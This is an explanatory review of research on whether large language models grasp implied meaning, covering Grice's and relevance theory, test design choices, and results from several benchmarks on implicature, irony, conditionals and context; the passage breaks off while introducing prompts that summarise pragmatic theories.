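# Pragmatic competence in large language models: the mixed evidence and the effect of prompt design

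## What is pragmatic competence, and how is a language model tested for it?

Pragmatic competence is the ability to infer what a speaker means from the words, the context and what the speaker could have said instead. Linguists study this ability in pragmatics, which covers language in use, as distinct from semantics, which covers what words and sentences mean in themselves. Researchers now test for it in large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The results conflict, and the same model can score well or badly depending on how researchers ask the question.

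Suppose Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." Esther takes this as a no, although Juan didn't mention the party. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses this exchange to introduce a test of language models.

Esther starts with the literal meaning of Juan's reply, which is that he has to work. She asked a yes-or-no question and assumes that his reply bears on it. Since he said neither yes nor no, she needs a link between work and the party. She knows that somebody who is at work on Friday night cannot also be at a party, and she infers that he has to work then, although he never said when. If he thought he could come, his reply would be irrelevant, and he can expect her to see that. So he must mean that he is not coming. People make this inference in an instant and rarely notice the steps.

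The "no" is not part of the meaning of the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* discusses a nearly identical exchange and changes the question to "What are you going to do today?" The same four words then convey only that the speaker is going to work. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. The difference between saying and implying also matters for honesty. Juan has lied if he has no work to do, but if he does have to work and fully intends to come to the party afterwards, he has misled Esther without lying.

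### Grice's account

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is normally a joint effort. His cooperative principle is that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute whatever its accepted purpose requires at that point. Under it he placed four groups of maxims: quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), quality (be truthful, and assert only what you have good grounds to believe), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity). Grice saw these as cases of rational cooperation in general. For example, if someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six.

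Grice derived a pattern of reasoning for the listener from this principle. The speaker has said *p*. There is no reason to think that he has stopped cooperating. He could not be cooperating unless he thought *q*. He knows that I can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop me from thinking *q*. So he means *q*. In Esther's case, *p* is that Juan has to work and *q* is that he is not coming. Grice counted an inference as a conversational implicature only if such an argument was available, though he did not suppose that listeners consciously run through it each time.

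Speakers can also break a maxim, either quietly to mislead, as in a lie, or openly to imply something, which Grice called flouting. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a letter about a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more about his own pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more. He is also not refusing to cooperate, since he bothered to write. The reader can make sense of the letter only by supposing that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not put that on paper. Irony works similarly with the maxims of Quality. When a man whose friend has just betrayed him says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about the betrayal, they look for a related claim that he could believe, which is the opposite.

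Juan's reply implies its meaning without such an open breach, as in another of Grice's examples, where someone tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark is obviously connected to the driver's problem, and the driver may infer that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell.

### Kinds of implicature

Three kinds of inference come up repeatedly in experiments on language models. One is scalar implicature, in which a listener infers from a weaker word that a stronger one does not apply. "John ate some cookies" normally conveys that he did not eat all of them, though in logic "some" means at least one and possibly all. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explains that listeners draw this inference because a speaker who believed John ate all of them would have said "all", which is more informative.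 The inference is stronger for some pairs of words than for others.

A manner implicature comes from how a speaker words something. "She stopped the machine" suggests that she did it in the usual way, perhaps by pressing the button. "She got the machine to stop" describes the same result, but the longer wording suggests that her method was unusual.

A particularised implicature arises only in a specific context, as Juan's "no" does. Likewise, "I have to work" declines an invitation only if someone has made one. "Some", by contrast, conveys "not all" in a great many conversations, so Grice's followers call that implicature generalised. A manner implicature can also be particularised, because "manner" refers to the source of the inference and "particularised" to its dependence on the setting. Grice gave a particularised example in which a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of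 sounds" matching the score of a song, instead of writing "sang".

A speaker can take back any of these implications without contradiction. "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do" is consistent, while "some athletes smoke; indeed, none do" is not. Juan could add "But I might be able to leave early", and Esther would no longer hear a refusal. Linguists call this cancellation and use it to distinguish what a speaker implies from what the words mean. It complicates test design, because a respondent who reads "some" as leaving "all" open has made no mistake in logic, and has only failed to draw a conclusion that most listeners would draw.

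Grice's account has well-known weaknesses. His reasoning predicts too many implications. "Several" is also more informative than "some", yet a person who says that some athletes smoke hardly ever implies that it is false that several do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points to uncooperative speakers. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he was elsewhere, even if everyone in court presumes that he is trying to hide the truth.

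The main rival account, set out in *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004), replaces the cooperative principle with the psychological claim that people automatically attend to whatever seems likely to yield the most worthwhile conclusions for the least mental effort. Anyone who speaks to us is asking for our attention, so we presume that the utterance is worth the effort and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. We then try interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that meets this expectation. If a colleague says "I've already written a third of the paper", we infer that she has written only a third, because a larger share would have been more relevant and no harder to say. Critics object that nobody can measure the conclusions or the effort, so the theory explains implicatures after the fact but doesn't predict them. Researchers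 have since put summaries of both theories into models' instructions.

### What a tester has to choose

Studies that test models on inferences like Esther's use three kinds of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so when given a question, it may answer or write more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses. A reasoning model has been trained to produce a long reasoning text, called its trace, before it answers. Ruis and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models before reasoning models came into general use. The models' scores are now out of date, but the study's design shows nearly every decision that a tester has to make.

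Ruis and colleagues took short exchanges from a collection that George and Mamidi had published in 2020, kept the 718 in which the reply amounts to a yes or a no, and set aside 600 of these for the test. The yes-or-no format makes scoring easy but leaves out much of what people imply. In their own example, someone asks "Can I use your stapler?" and hears "Here's the key to my office." The reply conveys permission, the stapler's location, and the fact that the office is locked, but a score for "yes" would register only the permission. Other testers have covered more kinds of implied meaning. For example, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, used 520 questions about polite deceptions, indirect requests, irony, broken maxims and metaphors.

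Ruis and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt, the text that the model receives. Three report the exchange in an ordinary sentence that stops after "which means", and the model only has to complete it. The other three list the question and the response under a heading such as "What is the intent of the following response, yes or no?" Linguists call this second type metalinguistic because the model must make an explicit judgement about a sentence or its meaning. Esther has to understand Juan's remark, but she never has to classify it.

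The prompt may also contain solved examples. Testing without any is called zero-shot, and testing with a few is called few-shot. Ruis and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 15 and 30 examples, drawn at random from the 118 exchanges they had kept out of the test. A tester can also ask for only the answer or have the model write out its reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Sato and colleagues compared an answer-only prompt with a step-by-step prompt, and compared both with prompts that summarised Grice's theory or relevance theory and instructed the model to reason accordingly. Ruis and colleagues also drew on Grice in their chain-of-thought prompts. The one they print instructs the model to assume that the person replying is cooperative, and the reasoning in its worked examples is based on the relevance of the reply.

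A less visible choice is how to read off the answer. The tester can let the model generate text and check whether it wrote "yes" or "no". The alternative is direct probability measurement, in which the model answers no question at all. Ruis and colleagues made two copies of each item, identical except that one ended in the right word and the other in the wrong one. Write *x* for the coherent copy and *x′* for the incoherent copy. The model passes the item if

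*p*(*x*) > *p*(*x′*),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the text. This is the more lenient method. A model passes when it rates "no" above "yes", even if it would really have continued with some third word. The researchers could not use it throughout, because they had no access to the probabilities of two of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For those they scored generated answers and added an instruction to output only "yes" or "no". Their comparison across models therefore mixes two ways of measuring.

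Finally, a test needs an answer key, the set of answers counted as correct. Ruis and colleagues checked theirs by giving every item to five native speakers of English, twenty people in all, who agreed with the key 86.2% of the time on average. Some disagreements came from exchanges that allow more than one reading and others from mistakes in the key, so a perfect score is not a sensible target for a model. An earlier implicature test in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, left out items that its creators found ambiguous. Ruis and colleagues kept such items because people often resolve ambiguity easily, and they considered this the skill being tested. Both policies are defensible, but they produce implicature tests that differ in difficulty.

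### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. Memory, distraction and error all affect performance, so a test score can misrepresent competence. For example, most people stumble over "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", though the phrase follows the rules of English and a patient reader can work it out with a pencil. The stumble is evidence about memory and doesn't show that the reader lacks knowledge of how relative clauses work. Chomsky also cautioned that speakers' reports about their knowledge of their language may be mistaken, so a theory of competence has to describe what they know rather than what they say they know.

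Chomsky was writing about human grammar. Cho applies his distinction between competence and performance to pragmatics and language models, following Hu and Levy, who proposed in 2023 that a model's probabilities be treated as evidence of its competence and its answers to prompts as performance. Whether a model has competence in anything like Chomsky's sense is a separate question, but the distinction helps describe the difficulty with the scores, which may reflect performance rather than competence.

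Cohere-command, one of the instruction-tuned models that Ruis and colleagues tested, got 60.2% of the items right with no solved example in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. With a single example, the same model got 72.8% of the same items right. One example on an unrelated topic can hardly have taught it how people hint, and the researchers suspected that the example mostly clarified the expected form of answer. If so, the lower figure understates what the model could do.

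Cho found a much wider gap with small models from the Qwen2 family. One test item began with "The movie is good", which by scalar implicature conveys that the movie is not excellent. When Cho compared the probabilities the models gave to a stronger claim, such as "The movie is excellent", and to its denial, the models scored very low because they gave the stronger claim the higher probability on most items. When Cho showed them both sentences and asked which one they could conclude from the original, they chose the denial so often that several scores came close to the maximum. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have reported either that these models do not draw scalar implicatures or that they almost always do, depending on the test.

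## Which experiments found weak pragmatic reasoning, and do newer models still fail?

Ruis and colleagues tested language models on 600 yes-or-no exchanges in 2022 and 2023, and most of the models did little better than guessing. The base models, including BERT, GPT-2, BLOOM, OPT and GPT-3, scored between 51% and 61% with no solved example in the prompt, while people scored 86.2%. In experiments published in 2026, much stronger models still scored below people. The gap is now modest on short invented exchanges and wider on real conversation, and part of it depends on how the researchers built the tests and scored the answers.

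### Yes-or-no implicatures

Ruis and colleagues compared base models with three groups of further-trained models to find out what kind of training helps with exchanges like Esther and Juan's. BlenderBot, which was further trained on dialogue, scored 53.4%. T0 and Flan-T5, which were trained with a single instruction for each dataset, scored 55.6% and 60.8%. The best results came from OpenAI and Cohere models, whose training data had a separate instruction for every example. OpenAI's older models in this group scored between 70% and 73%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%.

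Cohere's models allow the cleanest comparison, because Cohere-command is the company's 52-billion-parameter base model with instruction tuning added (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). One solved example raised Cohere-command's score from 60.2% to 72.8%, but raised the base model's only from 58.5% to 63.0%. The gap between the two models was therefore 1.7 points without examples and 9.8 points with one, so a test without examples would have missed most of the difference. It is less certain that instruction tuning explains the results of OpenAI's models, because the company did not publish how it trained them and they may have other advantages.

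Ruis and colleagues suspected that solved examples mostly show a model what form its answer should take. To test this, they repeated the one-example and five-example tests on Cohere-command and text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, with "yes" and "no" assigned to the examples at random. Neither model did worse. Randomly labelled examples cannot teach a model which replies mean no, so the researchers took this as confirmation.

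They then wrote out the reasoning in five solved examples, so that the models would reason before answering too. The results for the whole group were:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
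| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Cohere-command | 60.2% | 75.4% | 75.3% |

When prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 matched the human average, while text-davinci-001's score fell by seven points. In one test item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it." The intended answer is yes, there is a bus, though it may not be punctual. Given five examples without reasoning, GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings of the prompt. When it wrote out its reasoning, it noted that the reply presupposes that there is a bus, and it answered correctly under five of the six wordings.

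Prompt wording mattered less here than one might expect. Across the six templates, the standard deviation of a model's zero-shot accuracy ranged from 0.3 points for BlenderBot to 7 for T0. The instruction-tuned models from OpenAI and Cohere outperformed the others with both styles of prompt. But all six templates require the same judgement, so this result does not cover larger changes to the task.

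Ruis and colleagues also sorted part of the test by type, finding 47 generalised implicatures, such as "Some" in reply to "You know all these people?", and 94 particularised ones, such as "I've gotta get up early" in reply to the offer of a nightcap. Particularised implicatures require the listener to connect the reply with the situation, and most models, like people, did worse on them. For GPT-4, the gap between the two types stayed large however many examples it was given. Its lead over Cohere-command came mostly from the generalised items, and the two models did about equally well on the particularised ones.

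### Irony, hints and rigid rules

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer represents a different kind of mistake, so the results show how a model misunderstood the speaker, which a yes-or-no score cannot. The items, known as PragMega, cover polite deceptions, indirect requests, irony, broken maxims, metaphor, humour and the coherence of sentence pairs, with 20 to 40 items for each. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable here. The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to discuss it. The wrong answers include a literal reading, that she thinks it is the best latte in town, and one that borrows words from the story, that the man makes unbelievable lattes.

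Hu and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-2 to text-davinci-002, without giving them examples, and compared them with 374 people. The smallest models performed at chance. The best, text-davinci-002 and the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5, came near human accuracy on some tasks. When text-davinci-002 missed the intended meaning, it usually chose the literal one, as people do when they err, so it seems to have had little trouble with the plain meaning of the sentences.

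The models were weakest on humour, irony and broken conversational maxims. Hu and colleagues noted that in all three a speaker violates an expectation, and suggested that the models might not represent such social expectations well. Text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline for only 55% of the jokes. When the researchers removed the story and left only the remark and the question, accuracy fell most on irony and least on metaphors and indirect requests, for both models and people. This suggests that the models used context roughly where people need it. But when the researchers scrambled the order of the words in the story, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. These models may have been relying on telling words like "angry" rather than on what happened to whom.

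*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) also reported sensitivity to such words as a main finding. Its collection is much larger, with 28,000 questions in fourteen tasks. They cover implicature, presupposition (what a speaker takes for granted) and reference, including words like "here" and "you" whose meaning depends on the situation. The nine models tested were versions of Llama 2, T5, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5. For comparison, three people answered a sample of 100 questions per task.

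Several of the tasks reuse the same sentences with a different question or hint, which shows whether a model's success on one version carries over to another. In one task, the first speaker uses a figure of speech, the second agrees or disagrees, and the model has to say which. In a companion task, the first speaker makes a statement, the second says "yes" and adds a figure of speech, and the model has to say whether the "yes" is sincere or sarcastic. The larger models did 13% worse on average at detecting sarcasm than at detecting agreement, while people did about equally well at both. For example, when a speaker agreed that a book was a quick read by calling it "a fun little jog", Llama 2 classed the reply as sarcastic. In another set of tasks, the model had to explain a figure of speech. A hint about the right reading raised accuracy, but a hint about why the wrong reading was wrong, which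 should be equally useful, lowered it by 20% or more. People's scores differed by about 1%. Sravanthi and colleagues suspected that the models were favouring whichever option shared more words with the hint. Llama 2 did better than people at metonymy, however, as when "hired guns" stands for the people who carry them.

The February 2023 version of ChatGPT failed in a different way, because context did not affect whether it drew scalar implicatures, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". In an earlier experiment, people imagined a member of their poetry club telling them that some people loved their poem, and 83% said it was not possible that everyone did. Only 58% said this when "loved" was changed to "hated", presumably because a tactful speaker might say "some" to soften "all". ChatGPT said it was not possible every time in both cases. With "or", it almost never drew the implicature.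 If Julie found a crab and a starfish, "Julie found a crab or a starfish" is logically true but misleading. When the sentence answered a question about what Julie had found, 67% of people called it false, compared with 41% when the question was who had found a crab or a starfish. ChatGPT called it true more than 99% of the time.

Few of these scores are good evidence about current models, because the newest model tested was GPT-4 from 2023. Language models are no longer close to chance at working out what people imply, as they first seemed to be. The more specific weaknesses reported, with real context, misleading cues and inflexible readings, are more likely to have lasted, and the experiments of 2026 test several of them.

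### ImplicatureX: accepting an implicature and giving it up

Listeners need to drop an implicature when the speaker cancels it. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicatureX, a 271-item test of this ability. In one item, Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and Aya says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo will infer that he could help by buying them. When Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo should become less sure.

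The test has four parts:

- 46 scalar implicatures from "some" to "not all", taken from recorded telephone conversations;
- 31 implied causal links between sentences in *Wall Street Journal* articles;
- 144 invented two-turn exchanges like Bo and Aya's;
- 50 implicatures from longer stretches of the telephone conversations.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 in many sizes, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (in a version dated March 2026). They tested the GPT models and Qwen 3 both with and without reasoning text before the answer, and call the setting with reasoning "Thinking".

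Each prompt gives the conversation and a possible interpretation, and asks whether the interpretation is true or false. Write *b* for the implied belief, *u* for the remark that implies it and *v* for the later remark that takes it back. A model recognises the implicature if

*P*(*b* | *u*) > *P*(not *b* | *u*),

that is, if it gives "true" a higher probability than "false" after the first remark. It recognises the cancellation if

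*P*(*b* | *u*, *v*) < *P*(*b* | *u*),

so that the second remark lowers the probability of "true" by any amount at all. It updates its belief correctly if it does both.

The invented exchanges come from older tests, including the PragMega items and the collection that Ruis and colleagues used, so they give an idea of how newer models handle familiar material. GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised 81% of them, and people recognised 91%. The model's score is well above those of the early base models, but the question is different, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

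Models did worse on real conversation than on constructed items. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues highlight the largest current model of each family. Among these, Llama 3.3 70B did best at recognising naturally occurring implicatures, with 60% correct compared with 78% for people, while GPT-5.4 Thinking got 44%. On updating, the best models in this group, including Qwen 3 32B Thinking, got 40% right, compared with 72% for people. Longer prompts do not seem to be the reason, since the length of an item was at most weakly related to the probabilities that Llama 3.3 gave. In *PILAPS* (2026), a test in English and Chinese, every model also did worse on extended dialogue than on constructed items.

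The gap in recognition on natural conversation amounts to nine of only 50 items. People and models also answered different questions. People rated how likely the interpretation was on a seven-point scale, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted an implicature as recognised if the average rating was above the raters' own usual level. The models had to call the interpretation true or false. In one natural item, the interpretation of "We're close to the golf course" is that the speakers play golf near their home. A careful reader could find that likely and still hesitate to call it true. This mismatch makes the exact size of the gap on natural conversation hard to interpret, but it can't explain the whole gap, because it also affects the invented exchanges, where GPT-5.4 Thinking came within about ten points of people.

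#### Right answers without the remark

A control by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues casts more serious doubt on the recognition scores. They removed the conversation from the prompt, left only the interpretation, and asked the models whether it was true as far as they knew. Even with no conversation to interpret, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the answer that counts as recognition for every scalar implicature.

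In one item, for example, the remark is that some places "really nail them for tax", and the interpretation offered to the model is that some, but not all, places do. Very few things are true of all places, so a model could guess that this interpretation is right without seeing the remark. It may also have learned from its training text that "some" and "not all" usually go together. In either case, a correct answer is no evidence that the model drew an inference from the speaker's choice of words.

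A tendency to say "true" has the same effect, because "true" is the correct answer to every recognition item. Some of the smaller models show how much this matters. The researchers' full results include these figures for recognition with and without the conversation:

| Respondent | Scalar, with / without | Invented exchanges, with / without | Natural conversation, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
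| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% / 100% | 77% / 88% | 60% / 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 83% / 96% | 81% / 44% | 44% / 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% / 100% | 71% / 100% | 70% / 92% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% / 100% | 59% / 91% | 78% / 58% |
| People | 100% / – | 91% / – | 78% / – |

On natural conversation alone, the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 matches people and outscores models many times its size. Gemma 3 4B also outscores Llama 3.3 there, but it scored even higher when it could not see the conversation. The smallest Qwen 3 model without reasoning called every interpretation false and scored zero throughout. These scores depend heavily on a model's tendency to answer "true". A program that always answered "true" would get 100%, so 50% is not really the chance level.

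GPT-5.4 Thinking looks better when its scores with and without the conversation are compared than it does in the headline comparison. The conversation evidently affected its answers, as its score rose from 44% without the conversation to 81% with it on the invented exchanges, and from 20% to 44% on the natural ones. Llama 3.3 scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking on natural conversation, but did slightly better without any conversation to read.

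#### What goes wrong in updating

A model can't pass the update measure by always saying "true", because it has to change its probability, but the score still combines two steps: recognising an implicature and becoming less confident of it when the speaker takes it back. On the 50 natural items, Qwen 3 32B Thinking recognised 21 implicatures (42%) and correctly revised 20 of them (40% of all items). People recognised 39 and revised 36. Once the model had accepted an implicature, it was as good as people at giving it up, so nearly all of its shortfall came from failing to recognise implicatures.

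The GPT models did far worse on cancellation alone. GPT-5.4 Thinking lowered its probability on only 36% of the natural items, while Qwen 3 32B Thinking did so on 84% and people on 92%. Part of that difference probably comes from the measurement. For the open models, the researchers could read the probabilities directly and detect even a slight fall. OpenAI doesn't give that access to its models, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of "true" answers, which can miss a small change and cannot fall if all ten answers were "false" to begin with. This may be why GPT-5.4 Thinking reached only 50% even when the speaker added an explicit denial, such as "I'm not saying that you could help", which a model like this can presumably follow.

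The lenient measure for the open models can count chance results as successes. The smallest Qwen 3 model had recognised none of the implicatures, yet it got 52% of the natural cancellations right, about what random changes in its probabilities would produce.

The researchers also replaced the cancelling remark with an irrelevant one or one that supported the implicature. GPT-5.4 Thinking kept its verdict on 96% of the natural items after an irrelevant remark, but became more confident on only 32% after a supporting one. They conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. That may be right, but a model that already answers "true" ten times out of ten cannot give that answer more often, so a confident model would also appear not to update its beliefs on this test.

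### Conditionals in four languages

Recent models handle "if" much as ChatGPT handled "some", by reading it in one fixed way. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models in October and November 2025 on conditional sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, and gave the same material to 313 native speakers. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B, along with some much smaller and older ones.

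The experiment relies on two kinds of conditional that look alike. When Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", people usually understand that he gets the money *only* if he mows the lawn. Linguists call this inference conditional perfection. In "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry, and the "if" clause only indicates when the information might interest him. Philosophers call such sentences biscuit conditionals.

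Neither reading follows from the logical meaning of "if". In classical logic "if *p*, then *q*" is equivalent to

not-*p* or *q*,

which is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. When *p* is false the sentence is true whatever *q* may be, so it gives no information about *q*. The perfected reading adds that *q* is false when *p* is, which turns the sentence into "*q* if and only if *p*". The biscuit reading adds that *q* is true regardless.

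In the critical items, *p* is false. In one, the lawn has not been mowed, and the respondent must say whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got €50; the correct answer in the key is "no". In another, John is not hungry, and the respondent must say whether there is pizza in the oven; the correct answer in the key is "yes". In the control items, *p* is true and the story makes clear whether *q* is true, so no pragmatic reasoning is needed.

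Models and people did equally well on the controls. On the critical items, people gave the expected answer for more than 88% of the ordinary conditionals and 57% of the biscuit conditionals, and the models as a group did much worse. Most of them followed one of two patterns. GPT-5, GPT-4o, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1 and several others followed the truth table for "if" and so missed both pragmatic readings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave the expected answer on 11% of the ordinary conditionals and 3% of the biscuit conditionals. Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4 Fast and others read every conditional as "if and only if". That is the expected reading only for ordinary conditionals, so Llama 3.3 70B scored 97% on those and 17% on the biscuit conditionals.

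Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to a "decontextualization bias", a preference for the literal form of a sentence over the cues around it. This describes the truth-table models but fits Llama 3.3 and similar models poorly, because they went beyond the literal meaning every time, even where people do not. Each group of models applied a single rule to both kinds of sentence, while people switched between the two rules, though not reliably.

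How serious this failure is depends on how one interprets the question. If the lawn is unmowed, Mary's promise does not settle whether Paul got €50, since he could have earned it by cooking dinner. "It doesn't follow" is therefore the correct answer in logic, and arguably a natural response to the phrase "based on what Mary says", but the answer key gives it no credit. The biscuit items are even more doubtful, because 43% of people's answers also missed the target. A model that always said the pizza was there would get full marks but resemble people less than one that said so about half the time. The results show that many strong models, when not asked for the conversational reading, choose the strictly logical answer where most people choose the conversational one, but not that the models would be unable to recognize that reading if asked for it.

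Newer or more elaborate designs did not help either. Average accuracy over the whole test was 64% for ordinary generative models and 65% for reasoning models, and it was nearly the same in all four languages. Models with public weights did not perform reliably better or worse than those without. GPT-5 did worse than Llama 3.3, which is older and smaller, so a better model does not necessarily sound more like a person on this test.

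### One question in many contexts

While the conditional items vary the sentence and keep the situation simple, *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes who asks it and where. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father sternly asks his daughter, who is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she hasn't done hers. A teaching assistant who asks it after realising that he posted the wrong assignment may be expressing regret.

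For each context, the model chooses among five possible meanings. The wrong options are the literal question and meanings the same words would have in other contexts, so all five fit the words and only the context shows which is right. This prevents a shortcut available in some of the scalar items in ImplicatureX, where a model can choose the interpretation because it is plausible before anyone has spoken.

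Arai and Ren had GPT-4o expand 30 everyday questions to 300 and write contexts and implied meanings for each. They then gave the results to 62 people and kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five agreed. The answer key is based on that agreement rather than on the meanings GPT-4o had assigned. On the items they kept, people chose GPT-4o's assigned meaning only 67% of the time.

The main comparison uses 400 difficult items. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored highest of the twelve models, at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 64%. GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 all scored 62%, and the small GPT-5-nano scored 45%. People averaged 88%. The paper's introduction lists GPT-4o as the best model, with 76%, which does not match the paper's table of results. Asking the models to explain each choice made little difference for most models.

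Some of the roughly 20-point gap, which looks large for such everyday questions, was inevitable because of how Arai and Ren chose the items. They picked the difficult ones partly because models and people had disagreed about them, so models were bound to do worse there than on a random sample. People could hardly have scored below 80%, because an item was kept only if at least four of the five annotators gave the answer that became the key. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%, which still leaves models behind people, but by much less.

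The mistakes are more informative than the total scores. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help. A model interpreted it as meaning that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage alone, apparently because it treated "confidently" as a sign of condescension. In another item, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks with a sheepish expression whether the child could turn the volume down. People understood that the parent wanted less noise and felt awkward about asking. The model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for having disregarded the child's love of music.

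In both mistakes, the model went further beyond the words than people did and gave too much weight to one detail of the scene. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in text-davinci-002, which tended to fall back on the literal meaning. The mistakes also differ from the logical caution of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conditionals. The failures in these experiments therefore don't fit a single description, such as "models are too literal".

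Arai and Ren also report that models can invent a plausible scene for a given hidden meaning but often fail to recover the meaning from a scene. They had 16 people write scenes for the same task. Other people compared the scenes in pairs and more often judged the models' scenes more original, but readers recovered the intended meaning more easily from the scenes that people had written. For a scene that uses "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" as an insult, one person wrote about a husband asking his wife the day after her cooking went wrong, while GPT-4o wrote about a grown-up child mocking a parent's messy dining area. People disagreed with GPT-4o about the meaning of so many of its own scenes that it seems to overestimate how much a listener can infer from a detail, both when it writes scenes and when it reads them.

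Arai and Ren then wrote instructions to prevent these errors. One told the model not to assume ill intent without evidence, and another told it not to read meaning into details that had no clear bearing on why the speaker was asking. A third told it to work out what the question means by itself, consider whether the context changes that, and then choose. On the full set, the prompts raised GPT-5-nano from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%, almost as high as GPT-4o. The step-by-step instruction helped most. The larger models hardly changed, and none reached the human average.

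## Which prompts raise the scores, and by how much?

Arai and Ren wrote their instructions after studying the mistakes that models made on their test. Other groups started from linguistic theory and put Grice's account of conversation into the prompt. They reported gains of 0 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, the simpler baseline prompt, and how much of the interpretation the new prompt supplied.

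### Solved examples with Gricean reasoning

Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023) reported the 24-point gain in *Is the Pope Catholic?*. They tested one model, text-davinci-003, on the 600 exchanges that Ruis and colleagues used and on 492 similar ones from BIG-bench. Their zero-shot prompt described an exchange between Esther and Juan and asked whether Juan meant yes or no. Their few-shot prompt added examples with answers but no reasoning. Their third prompt included the reasoning for one "no" example and one "yes" example.

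The "no" example is a version of the party exchange, and its solution follows Grice's pattern almost line by line. It also states the background knowledge Esther needs, that work usually takes priority over a party.

| Prompt | BIG-bench items | Ruis and colleagues' items |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 68% | 63% |
| Examples with answers only | 77% | 71% |
| Examples with Gricean reasoning | 91% | 87% |

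The model copied the pattern on new items. In one, Esther asks "Can he walk now?" and Juan replies "He is as strong as an ox." The model wrote, as the relevant background knowledge, that such strength suggests a person can walk, and it answered yes.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the model had surpassed the average person. On the items from Ruis and colleagues, the model's lead over the human average is less than one point. On the BIG-bench items, they compared the model with the same human average, although that average comes from a different test.

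The gain is also large partly because the starting score was low. The same model scored higher without examples in Ruis and colleagues' own tests. The new 87% is 16 points above that score and only 3 points above their score with worked reasoning. Kim and colleagues' zero-shot prompt seems to have biased the model towards one of the two answers. Precision, the share of a model's "yes" or "no" answers that are right, was 0.74, while recall, the share of the true "yes" or "no" items that it finds, was 0.65. If these figures are averages over the two answers, a gap like this arises when a model gives one answer too often. With the written-out reasoning both figures were 0.87, so part of the improvement may have come from removing this bias.

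Kim and colleagues did not try examples with reasoning that made no use of Grice's theory, so their results can't separate the effect of the theory from the effect of writing out any reasoning at all.

### Summaries of a theory

Sato and colleagues made that comparison using prompts without solved examples. They gave six models their 520 questions from PragMega without telling them each question's kind. The baselines were the step-by-step prompt and the answer-only prompt, which included a threat of a penalty for any text beyond the answer.

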